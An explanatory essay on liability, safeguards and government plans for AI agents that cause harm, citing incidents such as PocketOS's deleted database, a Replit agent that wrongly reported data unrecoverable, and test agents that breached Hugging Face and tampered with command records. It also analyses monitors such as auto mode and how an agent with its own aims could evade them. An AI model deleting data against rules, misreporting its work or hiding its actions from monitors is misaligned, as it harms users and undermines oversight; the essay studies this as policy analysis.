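California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. This should discourage companies from planning to blame the agent. But the law creates no new duty, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

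### Suits and bills up to December 2026

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September, relying partly on AB 316. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a system or causes someone to do so. Under AB 316, OpenAI cannot argue in its defence that the agents acted by themselves, but the nonprofit still has to show what OpenAI knew. The nonprofit is seeking an order against unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

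California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November that avoids the question of intent to hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing they were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI said the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

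According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. A court might count violations differently, for instance by including misleading statements to customers, and reach a much larger sum. But the orders California wants seem more likely to influence the company. They would force OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

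Several bills in Congress would move liability towards developers. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, describes a bill that would class AI systems as products. The Washington Examiner reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in July 2026, would let the government order a shutdown of dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) covers an October bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

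The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced at about the same time, deals most directly with the lack of intent. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. The "should have known" standard would cover the decisions that OpenAI made in July, but it also comes close to making carelessness a crime.

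None of these bills had become law by early December. On 2 December, Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws.

### Deployers who can't pay, and harms that nobody can prove

Liability affects people only as far as they have something to lose. If the garden centre has just £1,000 that a court could take, the valve reduces its own expected loss by only:

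(0.10 − 0.01) × £1,000 = £90

It would then save money by leaving the valve out and going bankrupt after a flood. Compulsory insurance could correct this, because an insurer that has to pay the full £4,000 has a reason to charge customers with valves less. But the insurer has to know how often agents cause floods, and there may be few past cases for new kinds of agent.

Some victims can't get compensation even from a defendant who could pay. Courts in Britain and the United States often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The dance school that refunded its students after the theatre's agent reserved every studio might recover nothing in negligence, even if it proved that the theatre was careless.

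Claimants also have to prove causation. *Acting with AI* warns that agents that run on schedules, keep memories between sessions and deal with other agents produce long, branching and partly hidden chains of events. If the garden centre's agent took its weather forecast from a second company's agent, the bookshop may not be able to show whose mistake turned on the sprinklers. The EU directive lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

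The July intrusion is unusually well documented. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have raised an alarm before the breach, and a claimant could use that estimate to help show that better monitoring would have prevented the harm. A company that expects lawsuits may publish less next time, so lawmakers who extend liability would be wise to also require incident reports.

Models with public weights weaken most of these rules, because the victim may never find the person who deployed a private copy. The developer is easier to find but can't recall the model or see who has removed its safeguards, and the EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Making the developer of an open model pay for every misuse might persuade some companies not to publish their weights. It wouldn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, or developers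 in countries that ignore such judgments.

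## Whether confirmation prompts, limited permissions and undo prevent faulty delegation

Potential liability for an agent's mistakes gives deployers a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't ensure that the precautions work. The usual precautions are making the agent ask before it acts, limiting what it can access, and making its actions reversible. Deployers need them because better instructions can't prevent every mistake.

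### Why instructions are always incomplete

Suppose a dentist falls ill and the receptionist tells an agent to move Thursday's appointments to next week. The receptionist doesn't add that the patient with an abscess can't wait, that patients don't want texts at 3 a.m., or that messages to a patient's workplace shouldn't mention treatment. A colleague would know all this. The agent may too, but it has to work out which unstated limits apply, and the receptionist can't easily tell beforehand whether it has.

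*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* describes a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The lawyer does not think to restrict it to the in-house team, and the assistant sends the brief to other people as well. Some limits are so obvious that hardly anyone would state them. In a case from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an Asian student at MIT asked an AI image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes.

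The receptionist could write a longer list of exceptions, but at some point it would be quicker to move the appointments by hand. Agents also lose track of instructions. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 38 of them, the agent ignored an explicit instruction. In 28, the software had condensed a long session to save space, and the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from. A better model might fix the first problem but not the second, because it still wouldn't have the instruction.

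An agent could instead ask about everything unclear, but a receptionist who has to answer a dozen questions about eight appointments gains little by delegating.

### What goes wrong in practice

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, many devoted to coding, where people discuss AI agents. They used a language model to find posts about agents that had handled a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect. It identified 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which fall into 23 types.

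The most common complaint on Reddit was about agents that kept running without making progress (15% of failures), followed by agents that ignored an explicit instruction (13%). Agents that acted outside the task made up 7.5%, and agents that took a consequential step without asking made up 4%. Users complained more than three times as often about agents that should have asked as about agents that asked needlessly. But these figures reflect what people post about, not how often each failure happens. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, the resulting ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit.

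Each of the 73 users also read and rated scenarios for five types of failure. They expected the types they considered more severe to be harder to notice. Bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without asking were both among the failures they considered severe and easy to miss. Nobody tested whether the users would notice a real case. Users' reports of past failures are also uncertain. Only one in 14 reported that an agent had exposed private information, but an agent can do this without its user finding out.

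The most common long-term response among users who had experienced a failure was to change their instructions. That may help when the old instructions were vague, but it does little when the agent ignores instructions.

People can also be unhappy with an agent that did its task well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students carried out five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. In one task, it wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing a preview. Most students considered the email adequate or good, yet all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part. *Assistant or Actor?* uses the term *delegation regret* for cases where the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without explicit approval.

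The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.65 for the email but only 2.40 for checking which assignment file to submit, although the researchers had designed the file task to have the highest stakes. The students could verify the agent's choice of file before doing anything with it, but they couldn't take back the email once it was sent. The tasks also differed in other ways, so irreversibility alone may not explain the difference in ratings.

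The scenario had asked for the email to be sent, and one student acknowledged telling the agent to send it. The student still wanted to check it before it went out, in case some context needed adding or removing. A final check is therefore useful even when the agent follows instructions, because people sometimes discover what they want only when they see the result.

### The deletion at PocketOS, step by step

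The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, destroyed PocketOS's live database, which was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. The AI Incident Database dates the loss to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the data was still missing. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts show that many safeguards could have prevented the loss.

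| Step | What could have stopped it | What was in place |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets mismatched credentials in the staging environment and decides to delete a storage volume | Stopping to ask the developer | Written rules against unrequested destructive commands, which the agent broke |
| It finds an access token in an unrelated file | Keeping tokens where the agent can't read them | No barrier between the agent and the file |
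| The token, created to manage web domains, also permits deletions | A token that works only for domains | Tokens for a single project or environment, but PocketOS had one for its whole account |
| Railway deletes the volume immediately | A confirmation that the agent can't supply, or a delay | A 48-hour delay on Railway's dashboard, but not for commands sent directly by software |
| The backups in the same volume disappear too | A backup stored elsewhere | Railway's own offsite copies for disasters |

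Only the first safeguard depended on the agent's cooperation, and that safeguard failed. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is true, the agent made an honest mistake about what it was deleting, and it also broke a rule restricting deletions.

A confirmation prompt in Cursor might not have saved the data, because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, with no indication that it held live records. A developer who also thought the job was staging work could easily have approved it. A prompt from Railway that identified the volume as a customer's live database would have been much more useful.

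Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit tokens and gave no warning of how powerful this one was. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live service, a token limited to the live environment would still have allowed someone to delete the live volume. Preventing that would have required a limit on the kinds of action the token allowed.

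On Saturday, customers arrived at car rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane helped the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software and to the backups.

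In a similar incident in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, despite an instruction to freeze all changes. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it worked.

### How often people approve harmful actions

Most permission requests are harmless, so people get used to saying yes. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approved 93% of them according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The second figure doesn't show that users miss 97% of harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests in a month, of which ten would do serious harm. A user who approves 97% refuses 30. If those 30 include all the harmful requests, none gets through.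 If the user refuses 30 at random, the expected number that get through is:

10 × 0.97 = 9.7

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers helps show where real behaviour falls between these extremes. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI model reviews actions in place of the user. The table applies the detection rates from both tests, and one from an earlier test of auto mode, to the ten harmful requests.

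| Who checks the request | Harmful requests caught | Expected to get through, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more earlier prompts | About 5% | 9.5 |
| Testers on average | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% | 8.3 |
| Earlier version of auto mode, on 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its authority | 83% | 1.7 |
| Auto mode, on the testers' commands | 89% | 1.1 |

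The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, in which repeated prompts wear down people's attention. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Adding human review to auto mode would have helped very little in this experiment, because the testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. Together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

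Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's database is at risk, and they may have been less careful. Anthropic also looked at sessions from real use that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but people may use manual approval and auto mode for different kinds of work.

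People outside the software industry did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

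Two differences probably explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the money or data involved, while a coding agent usually shows a command that may be hard to interpret. Unrequested actions were also common in Yan's simulated day, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Real harmful requests are probably rare too, so the result from the coding sessions is more relevant to everyday use. Some approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have liked the idea.

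Approval habits don't always reflect what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired or under pressure to deliver work on time. Some users skip permission prompts entirely. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of their 290 reports.

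Experienced users seem to replace approving each action with watching the agent as it works. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching can catch a task that slowly drifts off course, but not a deletion as quick as the one at PocketOS. Checking the finished code doesn't make up for this because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces.

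People do scrutinise some requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so the user can object to it. Asking once about a 50-step plan is therefore probably a better use of the user's attention than asking about each step. But the agent may still depart from the plan and do things the user never approved.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

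The dentist's receptionist could let the agent move appointments but not cancel them or open clinical notes. The agent could not then reveal a patient's treatment from those notes, however badly it misread the request, but it could still move the patient with the abscess to next week.

Task-specific credentials apply least privilege to passwords and tokens by making each one work for a single job and expire soon afterwards. Railway now offers agents a connection of this kind. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent receives a short-lived token that nobody has to store in a file. This removes the kind of forgotten token that the agent at PocketOS found. An agent can still misuse a tool that it has permission to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" through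 this connection.

Deployers also have to keep agents from choosing their own access. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the assignment.

Limited permissions can make an agent less useful. Zhong and colleagues gave several coding agents 112 simple file tasks, some of which required files outside the project folder. Google's Gemini CLI completed 92% of tasks inside the folder but only 55% of those outside it, mostly because its built-in policy blocked access. OpenAI's Codex completed every task, but often had to run a command twice, first inside a restricted environment and then outside it with the user's permission.

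Such restrictions address a real danger, since 42% of the harm that Zhong and colleagues analysed reached beyond the project folder. But people may switch off a limit that blocks too much ordinary work, which leaves them with less protection than a looser limit they would have kept. In one report, a Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

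Deciding permissions as the need arises can reduce this burden. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that asks the user when an agent first tries to reach a sensitive location and remembers the answer. Claude Code completed 99% of the 112 tasks with it and 98% without it, and user interventions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. The test software approved every request, so these results show that YoloFS asks less often but don't test whether people answer its questions better.

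Users could instead set rules in advance. Yan let some participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while participants who were asked about every action approved 40%. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 but didn't reliably save time overall, because participants first had to set them.

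Yan isn't certain why approval rose. Perhaps having written the rules made people more confident that the remaining requests were acceptable. A company that introduces such settings should still choose sensible defaults, such as a spending limit, because many people will leave the difficult decisions open.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Undo works even when nobody recognised the danger beforehand. Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the harms whose outcome was known were partly or wholly unrecoverable. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. Three techniques could move more cases into the last group:

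- **Delayed deletion** hides data for a set period before destroying it.
- **Snapshots** record the state of a system at intervals, so that someone can return to an earlier one.
- **Staged changes** keep an agent's work separate from the real files until a person accepts it.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the loss in time. PocketOS noticed immediately, but if an agent deleted data on Friday evening and nobody noticed until Monday, Railway's 48 hours would have run out. Snapshots also need protection from the agent. Programmers often rely on Git, a tool that records earlier versions of their files, but it usually keeps that history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

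YoloFS combines snapshots with staged changes. To test it, Zhong and colleagues devised 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program that was supposed to tidy up code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in ten of the tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command. In eight tasks, it recognised the problem and returned to an earlier snapshot without help.

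In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. In one, a setup script had replaced the user's settings with defaults. YoloFS still held the changes for a person to review, so the original files were still intact. But the researchers didn't test whether people would notice the problem before accepting the changes. The projects also had no more than 41 lines of code, and changes to a real project would be harder to review.

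Undoing an agent's changes can't make people forget messages they have already read. If a dentist's agent tells an employer about a patient's treatment, the dentist can restore the appointment book, but the employer will still know about the treatment. Some disclosures are easier to remedy than others, since a company can replace a leaked password but not a leaked diagnosis. A mistaken payment may be recoverable if the recipient cooperates or the bank can reverse it.

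The deployer can sometimes delay such an action so that there is time to cancel it. The dental practice could hold every message for ten minutes, or queue payments for a person to release at the end of the day. A delay suits routine notices about next week's appointments, but a message to the patient with the abscess may need to go immediately.

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service appeared irreversible. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day at that rate would need permission for:

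1,000 × 0.008 = 8

Eight prompts a day are much easier to take seriously than 1,000. The estimate comes from Claude's classification of individual actions, and nearly half of the sample was software work. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a far higher share of irreversible actions. Reserving prompts for irreversible actions still looks like the best division of labour, provided the prompt shows the actual email, recipient or amount. Making prompts rare probably isn't enough by itself, because Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands early in their sessions.

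### Malicious deployers and agents with aims of their own

Few of these safeguards hinder a malicious deployer, because the deployer controls them and can destroy the backups. For example, Anthropic's auto mode does not approve sending secrets to outsiders, but users can switch to another mode or run the command themselves.

The exceptions are limits controlled by someone other than the agent's user. Railway's delay could protect the furniture retailer from the dismissed employee whose login still works, as long as that login can't shorten the delay. An employer can limit what an employee's agent may do, and a bank can hold an unusual payment even if the customer has approved it.

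Only safeguards enforced outside the agent are dependable against an agent with its own aim. PocketOS's written rules failed because only the agent applied them. Crane argues that enforcement belongs in the services an agent uses, such as in how they issue tokens and handle deletions. YoloFS follows the same principle by preventing the agent from accepting its own changes, approving its own requests or altering the rules.

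*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that coding agents are designed to try alternatives after a refusal, which is useful when the alternative is safer. But an agent may also look for a way around the restriction, so auto mode stops letting it continue unattended after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The model that reviews the actions also doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something dangerous.

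Anthropic lists excessive eagerness to help, honest mistakes, prompt injection and goals of the agent's own as four reasons why an agent might attempt a dangerous action. Auto mode responds to all four by blocking the action. But Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly for overeagerness and honest mistakes, for which it had real examples, and wrote that it wasn't seeing agents pursue their own goals in practice. The detection rates of 83% and 89% may therefore overstate how often auto mode would catch an agent that deliberately makes a harmful action look routine.

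Undo is also less reliable against such an agent. In the eight tasks where Claude Code reversed the damage itself, it was trying to do what the user wanted, and an agent that intended the damage would have left it in place. The user could still reject the changes at the end. But in one speed test of YoloFS, the changes covered more than 100,000 files, and a person would be unlikely to find a harmful change that an agent had hidden among them.

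## What current adaptation plans cover

A firm can keep a backup where its own agent can't delete it, but it can't send patches to every hospital in the country or make an AI company disclose an attack. Measures on that scale depend on plans by governments, AI companies and international bodies. If these plans are designed only for harms with a human wrongdoer, they may do little when an agent misreads an instruction or pursues an aim of its own.

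A plan can assume a wrongdoer in the threats it describes or in the measures it recommends. The measures matter more, because a plan written with terrorists in mind may still recommend backup generators, which also help when an agent cuts the power by mistake.

### The adaptation framework's own examples

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate their framework with a table of three risks. In one, someone spreads AI-generated media to manipulate an election. In another, terrorists use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid. In the third, institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until nobody effectively oversees the most important ones.

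Of the three risks, election manipulation and cyberterrorism involve malicious people. The third, growing reliance on AI, involves no malice. It is a structural harm because institutions choose to hand decisions over to AI. Bernardi and colleagues add that the result could be catastrophic if the AI's goals conflicted with ours, but in their example such goals worsen a harm that has already begun. None of the three risks begins with an agent acting without being asked, and none is an ordinary case of a botched instruction.

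The framework is broader than these examples because it allows for accidents and cases with no user. Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that these are the most likely or important risks. Only two of the 20 measures in the table clearly need a human culprit: criminalising election interference and international justice agreements against cyberterrorists. Officials can, for example, rerun a manipulated election without knowing who manipulated it.

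Several measures against over-reliance, such as requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions or removing a harmful AI system from its role, would also apply to an agent pursuing its own goals. But the paper also discusses a defence that fits awkwardly with its definition of adaptation, which is to make AI systems act as people wish even when people can't supervise them. This changes the AI system rather than the society around it, so a planner who applied the definition strictly could easily leave an agent's goals to its developer.

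### Government and industry plans

President Trump signed an order on AI security on 2 June 2026, less than six weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) describes a policy of hardening computer systems against "external threats" and protecting American inventions from theft by adversaries, but most of its measures would work against any intruder. It directs officials to defend federal systems better and make security tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

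These measures could help a rural hospital fix a security flaw before a criminal's agent or a straying test agent exploited it. They would help much less if the hospital told its own agent to remove duplicate bookings and it cancelled a week of dialysis appointments, because the agent already has access.

The order's section on prosecuting hackers does require a wrongdoer. It mentions AI agents, but only as something a person employs.

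The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that the tests measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The results are useful whether a person or the model itself might direct the attack, but they don't show whether a model would hack unasked. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), so outsiders can't check whether it also tests for unasked hacking.

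The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals more directly with what models do on their own. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), under the accord developers should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that the models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee should then check that these controls work.

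This wording covers both an agent that cheats on an assigned test and one with an aim of its own. But most of the accord concerns how companies build and test models, so it falls largely outside Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation. It calls for companies to fix problems that their own checks identify, not to remedy outsiders' losses. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Asked about models that aren't used for good, Trump said "we are going to nab them" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, which can arrest a hacker but not an AI agent.

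Companies that deploy agents have plans too. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sets out 16 indicators of how a company affects society's ability to withstand failures by agents, and applies them to 21 public documents from Microsoft. The documents were strongest on agents' identities and permissions, testing before release, and security products. They were weaker on emergency shutdown duties, remedies for people harmed, and disclosure of incidents. The assessment covered only what Microsoft had published, so the company may do more in practice. But Simons and colleagues chose Microsoft partly because it publishes unusually full documents, which makes the gaps more significant.

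### International and British work on resilience

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a section on resilience, meaning society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its table of example measures has one row each for biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and harms from fake media and manipulation. All three rows mainly concern deliberate harm. Some of the measures, such as screening customers who order dangerous materials, only help when someone intends harm, but others, such as offline backups, can also help when no one does.

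A fourth row lists measures for many kinds of risk, including audits, incident response and insurance. It also recommends keeping people involved so that critical services continue when an AI system fails because of "attacks, errors, or unexpected behaviour", which covers all three sources of harm. At the hospital, a nurse with authority to restore the dialysis bookings could help regardless of what had cancelled them, but the row doesn't specify which decisions need a person or what that person should be able to stop.

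The examples in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lean toward malicious use. Its section on incident response and resilience singles out preparations for AI-enabled terrorism and cyberthreats, but it recommends helping institutions recover from disruptions in general too.

British efforts are less tied to one source of harm. The UK cyber agency's August advice on running agents covers mistakes as well as malice. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded grants of up to £200,000 for projects to safeguard societal systems, which could cover harms from any of the sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the total at up to £4 million and notes that known spending on resilience remains small compared with investment in AI.

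### What incident-reporting laws count

California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53*. A California Assembly analysis lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a person is hurt or killed
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
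- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident to its Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Deception counts as an incident only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

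SB 53 covers some incidents that need no human wrongdoer, including loss of control and deception by a model, so not every plan assumes one. But its thresholds are high. Lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. The loss-of-control category wouldn't apply if an agent pursuing its own goal copied itself to a hospital's servers and nobody was hurt.

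The July intrusion is a borderline case. Nobody was injured, so it doesn't count as loss of control under this law. It might count as deception, because some agents tampered with the records of their commands during a test designed to measure hacking, not concealment, but someone would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The PocketOS deletion almost certainly falls outside all four categories.

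Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These reports could reveal patterns that no single victim would see, but they help a victim only if the regulator or the company also warns that person.

### Official statements before and after July 2026

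American statements just before the intrusion mostly treated AI as something attackers use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 9 July 2026, observed that the June order frames AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging "attack vector" (a route by which an attacker gets in).

Lawmakers reacted quickly to OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Two days later, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026) reported on the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt models. Six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. Neither proposal depends on finding someone with malicious intent.

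Other responses returned to familiar threats. At a Senate hearing the following week, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, described the escape as unprecedented. According to the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she then turned to biological weapons and what "malign actors" might do. Her witness, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, recommended hardening infrastructure and testing models before deployment. Both measures would be useful against an agent that broke out by itself, but neither would help a victim discover that the agent had been there.

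By September, the accord included alignment and unintended hacking. The intrusion and similar disclosures probably contributed, since three signatories had reported such incidents. Officials knew of the problem before July, though. SB 53 already covered loss of control, and in February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had mentioned unexpected behaviour. The clearer change is that American leaders began asking developers to control what their models do unasked, while measures for everyone else changed much less.

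### Which measures the plans contain

The table lists a well-supported measure for each source and stage and shows whether the plans include it. A measure counts as partly covered if the plans only propose it or leave out an important part of it.

| | Malicious use | Faulty delegation | Self-originated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make accounts harder to break into and prosecute attackers within reach. **Covered** by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the June order | Give an agent only the access its task needs. **Partly covered** by British advice and Microsoft's documents | Limit the passwords, money and computing an agent can obtain. **Partly covered** by British advice on access and the accord's clause on unintended hacking |
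| Defence | Patch flaws and separate networks. **Covered** by the June order and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Make services delay irreversible actions or require approval that the agent can't give. **Barely covered**, through general calls for human oversight | Block the agent at its target and let whoever runs the model halt it. **Partly covered**: the June order hardens targets, but the power to halt models is only a proposal |
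| Remedy | Restore systems from offline backups. **Covered** by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Restore data from backups the agent can't reach and compensate outsiders. **Partly covered**, through backups meant for cyberattacks and general support for insurance | Find any copies, cancel the passwords the agent took and warn victims. **Barely covered**: SB 53 requires some reports to the state |

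The malicious-use column is full, so the claim that plans assume a wrongdoer is largely right about the threats they describe. It is only partly right about the protection they provide, because several measures in that column, such as offline backups, also protect against harms from other sources.

The areas that current adaptation plans cover least are defence against faulty delegation and remedies for harm from an agent's own goals. China's emergency guide for AI services and RAND's recommendations on loss of control cover only parts of the second.

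### Why two cells are nearly empty

National plans probably neglect defence against faulty delegation because a mistake by a firm's own agent seems to be a matter for the firm. The June order concerns national security and outside threats, and courts can deal with some of the losses afterwards. Leaving these mistakes to firms and courts is reasonable when a manager loses the firm's own files, but less so when a mistake harms patients, or customers who never chose to use the agent.

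There is some interest in filling this gap. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* recommends security standards for institutions that deploy agents, and cites a case in which Replit's agent deleted a live database. Such standards could require a delay before permanent deletion. Services might not add this delay unprompted, because it inconveniences customers who want something deleted. Simons and colleagues found that Microsoft's researchers take reversibility seriously, but that the company's commitments don't go as far as its research.

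Unclear definitions help explain the lack of remedies for agents with their own aims. The framework that Simons and colleagues adapted was designed to assess countries. Its creators considered including loss of control, but chose cyber, chemical and biological risks because the definitions of loss of control weren't ready. Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticising a proposed federal framework, also says there is no agreed way to evaluate loss of control. But it says the same of cyber and biological capabilities, which planners have addressed anyway. Simons and colleagues also found existing definitions of loss of control good enough to assess a company.

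The lack of precedents probably matters more. The resilience measures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* come from experience with risks that didn't involve AI. Governments know how to respond to epidemics and break-ins, but they have never had to find the copies of an agent that nobody directs. There is also little evidence yet that they need to, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of its incidents, so it would be hard to justify spending as much on this cell as on ordinary cyber defence.

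Incentives are another reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the benefits of resilience are spread across society, so each organisation tends to invest too little in it. Warning victims is an especially clear case, because the developer bears the embarrassment and legal risk while others benefit.

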